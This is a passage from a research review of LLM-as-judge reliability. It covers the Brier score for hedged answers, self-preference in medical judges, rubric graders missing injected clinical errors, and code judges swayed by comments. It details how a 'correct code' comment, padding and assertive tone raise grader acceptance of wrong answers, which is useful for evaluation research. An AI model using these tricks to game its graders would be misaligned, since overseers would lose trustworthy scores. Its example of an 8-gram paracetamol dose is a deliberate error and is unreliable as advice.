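$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose readers take a flat statement to mean 99% and "probably" to mean 80%.

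| Wording | Probability | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| "Probably" | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| "It could go either way" | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The short paracetamol answer, which gave "probably" 4 grams, gets a penalty of 0.04, while the confident answer recommending 8 grams gets 0.98. Hedging slightly increases the penalty for a right answer, but reduces the penalty for a wrong answer by more.

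The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model does best on average by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the wording, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. A model that is right 80% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.16 if its stated confidence is 80%, about 0.20 if it is 99%, and 0.25 if it is 50%.

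Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a grader adds $p$ points for a right answer and subtracts $p$ for a wrong one. The same model would expect 0.48 points for saying 80% and 0.59 for saying 99%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence. A reward model that favours high stated confidence whether or not the answer is right would be even worse.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was right to prefer the assertive answer when both answers were correct, though the margin should be small. When both were incorrect, it should have preferred the hedged answer, which is the less serious error, but it chose the assertive one 116 times and the hedged one 30 times. When both are held with more than 50% confidence, a right answer always gets a lower penalty than a wrong one. EMBER's judges therefore made a mistake when they chose a plain wrong answer over a mildly hedged right one,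 however the hedge is interpreted.

*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces parts of the grading instructions for SimpleQA, a factual quiz, which use a cruder rule. A hedged answer counts as correct if it fully contains the right answer, and a wrong answer is marked wrong however much it hedges. The rule doesn't penalise honest doubt, but it doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt accurately either.

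The Brier score is harder to apply to prose than to numbers because people disagree about what "probably" means, and an answer may contain many claims but only one hedge. Some hedges aren't about the main claim. In the short paracetamol answer, "I am not sure that limit suits you if you drink heavily" is a warning, which a grader should score as medical content.

Models can also use hedges to avoid commitment while still passing on bad information. *MARO* (2026), which tested question answering over Korean policy reports, describes a system that noted the evidence was missing and then supplied a nearby figure, sometimes from the wrong year. That could mislead a reader as badly as a confident error. The Brier score would still give a penalty of 0.64 for a wrong figure offered as "probably" right. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, instead allows one to three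 hedges in a typical caption of 150 to 300 words and reduces the reward beyond that. This limit discourages models from hedging everything, but it doesn't account for whether a particular hedge was justified.

To judge whether a hedge is justified, a grader would need a good estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Models may be especially bad at making this estimate for their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models had worse Brier scores for answers they had supplied themselves than for answers that came from a user.

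### Tests on judges from 2026

There is little evidence on how current judges treat a hedge by itself. Lukassen and colleagues left hedging out of their comparison of judges from 2024 and 2026. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a 500-sample confidence test that pairs an assertive wrong answer with a hedged right one. Because both answers change at once, the test can't show whether a judge that fails favours assertion or penalises hedging. EMBER's nine combinations can distinguish these two effects.

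The most direct test of recent models points in the opposite direction from EMBER. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, took 96 answers to questions about images and changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points from original averages of 2.1 to 2.4. They also flagged fewer answers as containing invented details, but only by one to three answers per judge.

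Liang and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that judges reward style over substance. That may be right, but they also added an opening phrase about the image and a sentence of filler, so the hedging might not be what raised the scores. The judges had also flagged more than half of the original answers as containing invented details. If so many of the claims were wrong, "appears to be" was often the better wording and would also earn a better Brier score.

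In a large set of preferences from GPT-4V, an older judge, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones when the two were of similar length. This is only a correlation, and the preferred answers may have been more careful in other ways.

The way a judge is asked to score seems to matter as well as the model used. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that confident wording could sway judges comparing otherwise identical summaries. They also found that a judge's verdicts were much less sensitive to irrelevant labels when it had to write down evidence for each criterion, then score from those notes alone without editing them.

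The broadest data come from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 21 judges, including recent open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, separately, the answer with more of each of 87 qualities, such as hedging or correctness. The researchers then estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall choice, on a scale where the average quality has a weight of 1.

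Hedging had a weight of 0.57 and confidence 0.83, compared with 3.94 for a correct final answer. These weights show the size of each effect but not its direction, and several of the 87 qualities overlap with hedging, which could make its weight look smaller. Still, they suggest that hedging has little influence on most choices between ordinary answers, which usually differ in many other ways.

Calibration, meaning how well an answer's confidence matches its accuracy, had a weight of 1.94. This is encouraging because the Brier score measures roughly the same thing. But the judges were much better at detecting hedges than at assessing whether they were justified. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 89% of the time on which answer hedged more, but only 62% of the time on which was better calibrated.

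## What graders reward and miss in medical answers

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared 71 human experts with six language models as graders of free-text answers. The models' scores correlated with surface features such as length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. The models also strongly favoured AI-written answers, although neither the models nor the experts could reliably identify them.

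Longer answers may deserve higher scores, so Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues also paired answers with the wrong questions and had them scored. Long answers kept their high scores, while short ones did not. A thorough explanation of how to use an inhaler should score badly as a reply to a question about back pain. If the questions covered related topics, a long answer would be more likely to contain something relevant by chance, but that would hardly justify a high score.

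They then steered a judge's hidden states and concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the preference for AI-written answers.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges prefer AI-written answers to human ones, possibly because the AI answers are wordier, but they also favour their own answers over those of other models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing which model had written them.

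A judge that puts its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank that a judge gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer:

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own author}$$

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the judge favoured its own answer. The answer's quality cancels out because both terms concern the same text. The average places in the table follow from the win rates and rank biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

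| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

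All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself near the top, while the others placed it in the middle.

The judges were probably reacting to something in the text, since naming the models reduced the average bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. The scoring criteria don't seem to cause the bias, which was 1.26 places when the judges ranked 100 sets of answers without any criteria.

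Longer answers tended to rank higher. Among answers to the same question, after adjusting for which model wrote them, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher and a score 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale. In 200 simulated consultations, the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. These are correlations, and the longer answers may actually have been better.

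However, length can't produce rank bias if all the judges favour it equally. If every judge moves a long answer up by one place, the gap between the rank its author gives it and the rank the other judges give it stays the same. Length could contribute only if the models that write long answers also favour length more than the other judges do. The evidence for this is mixed. Doubling an answer's length was associated with 0.54 places less rank bias on the physicians' questions, but 0.24 to 0.33 places more in the consultations.

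Style is a more plausible explanation, since a model may prefer phrasing and organisation like its own. The judge may also share the answer's mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that a judge may appear to favour itself on questions it gets wrong, even though it would give the same verdicts whoever had written the answers. For example, a model that wrongly treats 8 grams of paracetamol a day as safe will write that in its answer, then give the answer credit when it acts as judge. Judges that apply the correct limit will mark the answer down, and the gap will count as rank bias.

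Physicians' ratings could help distinguish between these explanations, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting them. Whatever the cause, the choice of judge can change a ranking. The two GPT judges had the largest biases, and Li and colleagues found that 90 of the 134 clinical studies they reviewed used OpenAI models as judges.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

There is some evidence that rubrics make graders less likely to reward length. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called RubricRobustness, in which negating sentences in an answer changed HealthBench scores a lot, while adding irrelevant text changed them far less. The paper's own experiments test whether rubric graders notice errors in medical answers.

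OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could fit each answer, such as wrong doses, missed contraindications, invented studies and unjustified certainty. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did not see the rubric, then made altered copies of the answers with one error each. Software limited how much of the text could change, and another model checked that the error could plausibly affect the patient's care. This produced 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers.

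Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 pairs, including some from two other error-writing models. Two reviewers saw each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The altered passage was highlighted, so this figure measures how serious the errors were, not how easily a clinician would spot them.

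A grader then scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs in which the original scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

A grader gets 1 if it always scores the original higher, and 0.5 if it ties every pair or picks winners at random. The same procedure produced pairs for HealthBench Professional and for LiveMedBench, a benchmark of medical cases from the internet.

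| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Version with the error scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three. When the HealthBench scores differed, the original won about 74% of the time, so the main problem was that most errors didn't affect the score. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 for HealthBench, which leaves fewer chances for an error to change a verdict.

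Some errors were much easier to catch than others. The next table compares the HealthBench results for seven types of error with clinicians' views of how much each type mattered. Each figure in the clinicians' column comes from only 18 reviews.

| Type of error | Reviews judging that it could change care | Original scored higher | Tie | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
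| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 94.4% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Missed contraindication | 94.4% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong threshold for action | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| Invented evidence | 50.0% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Overconfidence | 66.7% | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% |

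The reviewers all thought that wrong doses could affect care, yet the grader scored the original higher in only a fifth of those pairs. Farrow and colleagues give 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol for a mild headache as one example of a dosage error, which is the same single dose as in the invented 8-gram answer. Physicians can foresee that a rubric on chest pain should mention emergency care, but they can't list every wrong number an answer might contain. For 72% of the wrong doses, the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

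Other graders did only a little better. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, with errors from a different model, GPT-4.1 reached an AUROC of 0.608, GLM 5.2 reached 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.656. When GPT-4.1 graded the original set a second time, the outcome changed in 13% of pairs, although the overall AUROC stayed almost the same. Chance therefore probably explains some of the cases in which an error appeared to raise the score.

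Graders also caught errors in longer answers less often. They had an AUROC of 0.608 on answers from o3, which had a median length of 492 tokens (words or parts of words), and 0.664 on answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model, which had a median of 204 tokens. Length statistically accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the differences between answering models. The answers also differed in content, so this isn't evidence of length bias. But if length does make errors harder to catch, long answers have an advantage even when the grader gives no credit for length, because they lose points for mistakes less often.

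### Overconfident clinical wording

The overconfidence errors come closest to directly testing confident wording in medical answers. These edits made a claim more certain than the evidence justified, for example by stating that a condition "is definitely cancer", without changing its subject.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Overconfident version scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
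| HealthBench | 73 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.541 |
| LiveMedBench | 171 | 9.3% | 80.7% | 10.0% | 0.497 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48 | 2.1% | 93.7% | 4.1% | 0.490 |

Across the three benchmarks, the original answer scored higher in about 30 pairs and the overconfident version in about 26, with 236 ties. None of the AUROC values is distinguishable from chance. These graders therefore failed to mark overconfidence down, but showed no sign of preferring it. On 82 HealthBench pairs for which a different model wrote the errors, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 all slightly favoured the original, with AUROC values between 0.579 and 0.604.

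If developers use the scores for training, a grader that preferred overconfident answers would teach a model to exaggerate. A grader that ignores overconfidence would not encourage exaggeration, but it also would not discourage it if another part of training rewards an assured tone. Giving a calibrated answer and an overconfident one the same score shows no confidence bias, but it is still a grading failure. An answer that says "definitely" when the claim deserves "possibly" should score lower, as it would on average under the Brier score.

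Gaps in the rubrics explain part of this failure. For 79% of the overconfidence edits, no question-specific criterion covered the altered claim. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion describing unwarranted confidence, but GPT-4.1 applied it to 1.4% of the original answers and only 15.1% of the overconfident ones. Clinicians also found these cases difficult, and the two reviewers agreed on whether the change could affect care in only three of nine pairs.

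Li and colleagues report that judges of medical answers are known to mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility. That may well happen when a judge gives an overall impression. But a rubric grader answers narrow questions, such as whether a reply recommends a blood test, and a more confident tone will often not change the answer.

### Which rubrics catch errors

Farrow and colleagues also used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a plausible false one. A question counts as hard if most of a panel of strong models failed to spot the false answer. The researchers kept 490 questions whose correct answers made sense without the research abstract they were based on, then compared three kinds of rubric.

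The first was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy and completeness. OpenRubrics, a rubric-writing model, produced about eight criteria per question, mostly phrased as general principles. RubricHub, a more elaborate system, produced about 29 per question, most of them naming particular facts. The table gives the paired AUROC for all questions, then for hard questions.

| Grader | General rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
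|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 / 0.397 | 0.626 / 0.513 | 0.785 / 0.736 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 / 0.500 | 0.658 / 0.582 | 0.817 / 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 / 0.641 | 0.669 / 0.580 | 0.826 / 0.792 |

With the general rubric, the result depended heavily on the grader's prior knowledge. Qwen did worse than chance on the hard questions, scoring the false answer higher 46.7% of the time and the correct one higher 26.2% of the time. Farrow and colleagues found that hard false answers scored well on criteria such as relevance and completeness, which they attribute to the answers being "confidently wrong". That explanation is plausible, but they did not vary tone separately from content.

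RubricHub's criteria narrowed the gap between graders by giving weaker models facts to check. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard questions fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Writing criteria for each question wasn't enough by itself, since GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the fixed list. More criteria didn't reliably help on HealthBench either. Questions with longer rubrics produced fewer ties but no higher AUROC, because the additional score differences included more that favoured the answer with the error.

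These results probably overstate how well RubricHub works, because it had access to the abstract that the correct answer came from, which most rubric writers don't have. A small model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well on the hard questions.

Asking the grader to look for a known type of error had mixed results. On HealthBench, a grader given a criterion about invented evidence flagged 90.6% of the invented studies and 1.1% of the matching originals. Farrow and colleagues then replaced some of the invented studies with real ones, but GPT-4.1 still called the evidence fabricated in 29 of 30 answers citing studies published after 2024 and in eight of ten citing earlier ones. The criterion had apparently led it to flag citations in general.

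Searching for outside evidence caught more of the missed errors. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally and used GPT-4.1 to split each answer into claims, about 32 on average. The model then searched Google and checked whether the results supported each claim. It isolated the injected error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, catching about 78% of the errors overall. It caught 25 of the 36 overconfidence errors.

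However, the same check also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified that o3's answers were free of errors. Without knowing how many were right, it is hard to tell whether the search mainly found mistakes or mainly cast doubt on correct claims.

### How often researchers check medical judges

Use of model judges in medicine has grown quickly. Li and colleagues found seven eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Only six of the 134 gave the judge retrieved evidence to check answers against. Eight used calibration, a category that includes swapping the order of answers and testing for a preference for longer ones.

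In their comparison of judges with human experts, median raw agreement was 83% (13 studies), median Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78 (10 studies), and median correlation was 0.69 (13 studies). These figures come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, although others may have checked their judges with different measures.

Those averages depend on what the judge had to do and whom the researchers compared it with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. A judge can therefore agree with experts on typical material and still miss deliberate errors, much as Farrow and colleagues found with rubrics.

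Model judges can agree very closely with experts on some tasks. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of three judges scored 80 summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' average, slightly above the 0.82 between a typical expert and the other experts. But the panel's score for one quality, such as fluency, predicted the experts' scores for other qualities almost as well, with a correlation of 0.85. The panel may have been scoring its overall impression of each summary rather than four separate qualities, although the experts' own ratings of those qualities may also have been correlated.

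The results were much worse in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which tested open models on German clinical text. Replacing the expert panel with a judge changed 57.2% of the rating categories and reversed 41.7% of the pairwise winners, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. The judge also missed 10% of the major or critical errors that clinicians had flagged. These judges, too, preferred model-written text to human-written text. Most of them agreed less with the experts when given detailed rules for each criterion. The judge that detected the most failing texts also raised many false alarms.

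## How comments, names and claims of correctness sway the grading of code

Code provides a cleaner test than medicine of whether a judge responds to presentation, because researchers can change a function's comments or variable names without altering what it does. A function that returns the wrong number is also wrong however its author describes it, whereas clinicians often disagree about whether a medical answer is overconfident.

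The faulty median function described earlier can be as short as this:

```python
def median(values):
    # Handles all edge cases, including lists of even length.
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Given 3, 1 and 2, the function sorts the numbers and returns the middle one, 2, which is right. Given 1, 2, 3 and 10, it returns 3, although the median is 2.5, halfway between the two middle numbers. Python ignores the comment, so deleting it doesn't change the output. If a judge rejects the function without the comment but accepts it with the comment, the comment caused the error. A judge might also reject working code if the author fixed the bug but left the comment "returns the largest value".

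### Comments inside the code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this kind of test in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one incorrect submission for each problem, and removed the comments from the code. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models. Each judge read the task and one program, reasoned step by step and decided whether the program was correct. The judges could not run the program and had no reference solution.

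Moon and colleagues then made six changes, one at a time, that did not alter what the programs did. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each change moved the share of programs that the judges accepted. The six-judge figures are averages over all judges and languages, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Change | Right programs, six judges | Wrong programs, six judges | Right programs, GPT-4o | Wrong programs, GPT-4o |
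|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment reading "correct code" | +17.0 | +15.5 | +6.3 | +11.0 |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | +1.9 | +4.9 | -0.3 | +4.5 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | -21.2 | -9.5 | -24.5 | -17.2 |
| Comment saying a novice wrote it | -6.7 | -4.4 | -5.2 | -6.3 |
| One unused function added | -1.4 | +1.4 | -4.3 | -1.0 |

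The "correct code" comment let more wrong programs pass, and so did the random names, to a lesser extent. Misleading descriptions caused the largest rise in rejections of correct programs, and comments about a novice author also increased them. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct Python programs and 37% of the wrong ones when they were unchanged, compared with 92% and 49% when "correct code" was added at the top.

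Overall accuracy can hide how a comment sways a judge. Without the comment, Llama 3.1-70B rejected about half of the correct Python programs, so a comment that made it more lenient raised its overall accuracy from 66% to 71%, even though the share of wrong programs it accepted rose from 16.5% to 41.9%.

Many of the expert comments also included assurances that the code was right, such as "ensures the right outcome every time". These were more emphatic than "correct code" but had almost no effect on average, which is hard to explain if the judges were responding to confidence. The "correct code" comment may instead have worked as a suggested answer, because "correct" was one of the two verdicts the judges could give. In an example that Moon and colleagues publish, the judge reasoned soundly but gave the wrong final verdict. Testing other claims, such as "this works", would help to show whether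 the comment worked as a suggested answer.

Misleading descriptions seem to affect judges differently. A language model wrote two or three false comments about what each program did, using terms from the task. In one published case, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a working program. A human reviewer might also object to such comments, but the judge only had to decide whether the code did the task.

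Moon and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for the Python problems and then trace each program through them in text, without running any code. Misleading comments then lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3 points instead of 11. But the claim "correct code" still raised acceptance by 8 points for correct programs and 7 for incorrect ones, compared with 8 and 12 under the original prompt. The new prompt also lowered the judge's average accuracy on unaltered code from 72% to 67%.

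### Longer names and unused code

Two of the six changes also made the programs longer. Moon and colleagues looked at these two more closely, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python.

They first varied the length of the random variable names from one letter to 48. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter than the original, meaningful names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Since a random 48-letter name is no more informative than a random two-letter one, this is reasonable evidence that length itself mattered.

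They then added more unused functions, which they took from correct solutions to other problems.

| Unused functions added | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight functions made the programs five to six times as long. Acceptance rose more for wrong programs than for right ones, so the gap between their acceptance rates shrank from 43 points to 36. Such additions are the closest equivalent in code to padding a written answer, although Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

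The choice of judge matters even more here. Of the six judges, only Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more correct programs, averaged over the languages, after a single unused function was added. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs and slightly fewer incorrect ones. It might have become stricter still with eight unused functions.

### Labels in the judge's instructions

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested 12 cues on judges that compared two answers. It used 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, from three tasks: writing code, repairing code and generating unit tests. The cues included the order of the answers, a claim that most developers preferred one of them, and the name of a well-known model.

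The paper's overview describes some cues as changes to an answer, such as comments claiming that it "definitely handles edge cases". But the prompts printed in the paper leave both answers unchanged and add a note to the judge's instructions. For verbosity, the note describes the first answer as extended and highly detailed and the second as concise. For tone, it describes the first as confident and constructive and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative.

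A comment in the code comes from whoever wrote the answer, but a note in the instructions comes from whoever is running the evaluation, so a judge has some reason to trust the note. These results therefore measure how suggestible the judges were, not whether they prefer longer or more confident code, because the code's length and confidence did not change.

The table shows how often two small open models chose the first answer in the code-writing task, depending on whether that answer was right.

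| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, answer right | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, answer wrong | Qwen3-4B, answer right | Qwen3-4B, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 55.7% | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 27.9% | 57.6% | 19.8% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 91.6% | 76.4% | 33.2% |

Both models chose an answer less often when the note called it extended, and more often when the note called it confident. A simple preference for length would predict the opposite of the first result. Each note described both answers, so the judges may have favoured the answer called "concise" or avoided the one called "hesitant".

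With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the first answer 93% of the time when it was right and 92% when it was wrong, so its choice depended almost entirely on the note rather than the code. Even without a note, the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When it judged the same code-writing pairs twice under identical conditions, it gave the same verdict only 59% of the time, compared with 84% for Qwen3.

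Training on code evidently did not protect Qwen2.5-Coder from these cues. Whether it made the model more susceptible to them is harder to tell, because the two models also differ in size and generation. Qwen3 gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, often because it kept writing until it reached its length limit, while Qwen2.5-Coder gave one in 99%. Qwen3's accuracy figures cover only the cases where it gave a usable verdict.

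Zhao and colleagues report similar effects for a GPT model, but those figures should not count as separate evidence. In the code-writing task, GPT's overall accuracy is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3's with no cue and with each of the 11 notes. The difference is always 8.50 points for code repair and 19.03 for test generation. Two models run separately would not produce such a pattern, so the published table probably contains an error. Until somebody explains the pattern, the paper's other results also deserve some caution.

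### Reviewers that reject working code

A judge swayed by claims of correctness will accept too much bad code, but several studies found models making the opposite error and rejecting code that works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a function that was either correct or buggy. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix.

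On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct functions when asked only for a verdict, 59% when also asked for an explanation, and 73% when asked for a fix as well. It accepted 2% of the buggy functions with the first prompt and none with the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct functions rose less, from 26% to 36%.

The models' reasons for these rejections mostly concerned how the code worked, and rarely its style or speed. In 48% of the 4,190 mistaken rejections, the model reported a logic error, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In 14%, it cited a requirement that the task did not contain. The models were apparently looking for faults and finding ones that did not exist, which is a different problem from being swayed by presentation.

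A judge can be far too strict on average and still be easy to sway. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1-8B accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs, but adding the comment "correct code" raised that to 46%.

In November 2026, Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's study with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026). Farrag also checked the labels used to mark programs as correct. The table gives the share of programs labelled correct that the models rejected.

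| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, disputed labels also checked by hand | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected about a third as many programs as the older ones, on the same set of programs and with the same scoring. Farrag cautions that the settings and system prompt also changed, so better models may not account for the whole drop. The last two rows also include Java translations of the HumanEval programs.

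Much of the remaining error came from the benchmark. One set of tests contained checks that the software never called, so any program that loaded without crashing would pass. Farrag also found real defects in 79 programs that had passed the stronger tests. Some were Java functions that failed when a number grew too large. In 29 of the 39 cases found in one round of checks, a model that rejected the program had correctly identified the defect. The search concentrated on rejected programs and may have missed defects in accepted ones, so the 3.7% and 5.9% figures could be slightly too low.

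Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) also found weak tests in another benchmark, where a function with an empty body passed the tests for nine of 230 Java problems (*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*).

Being able to run code does not guarantee better judgement. Farrag gave OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run the HumanEval programs. The agent accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18% of those that had passed the stronger tests. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, it ran only its own fixed version instead of the submitted program, so the results could not show whether the original was faulty.

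In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found the same imbalance in models' errors when they reviewed hardware code. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit descriptions, stripped of any comments that hinted at the answer. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. They varied much more on correct code, where Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 13% and the older GPT-4.1 59%.

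The order of the output greatly affected the weaker reviewers. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the logic before giving its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Telling models to trace the logic after the verdict did not help, because they rarely changed a decision they had already written. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, which may be why requesting an explanation did not make their reviewers more accurate.

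### Judges that accept broken code

Other studies found judges that were too lenient. Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge Java and Python functions, some written by people and some by the models themselves, in 2,686 assessments. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but accepted about half of the wrong functions, and the smaller models could barely do the task. GPT-4-turbo did better at rating written summaries of code, where it agreed moderately well with human raters.

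*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that three small open judges accepted between 26% and 60% of wrong programs. All three accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of this kind would therefore catch fewer errors than expected from their individual scores.

The type of bug may explain part of the disagreement between the strict and lenient results. Mahmud compared model-written bugs with artificial ones, such as a swapped operator, in the same 42 circuits. Reviewers missed 28 of 504 model-written bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Model-written bugs may be harder to spot because the code can look right as a whole, while an artificial change may stand out. Many of the buggy programs in Jin and Chen's study contained injected faults, so low rates of false acceptance there may not apply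 to model-written code.

### How much of this concerns length or current models

Most of the evidence for length bias in code comes from Moon and colleagues' tests with longer names and unused functions, but they measured the effect of increasing length on only one judge in one language. Their strongest results concern comments that claim correctness or misdescribe the program. Zhao and colleagues' verbosity note provides no evidence about length because it left the code unchanged.

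Farrag and Mahmud tested how often 2026 models reject working code, and the best models rejected little of it, but neither varied comments or names. The experiments that did vary comments used judges from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures are poor guides to how much a false comment would sway a current model. A developer could easily measure this by adding the comment "correct code" to programs that fail their tests and counting how many more the judge accepts.

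## Length-controlled scores on leaderboards

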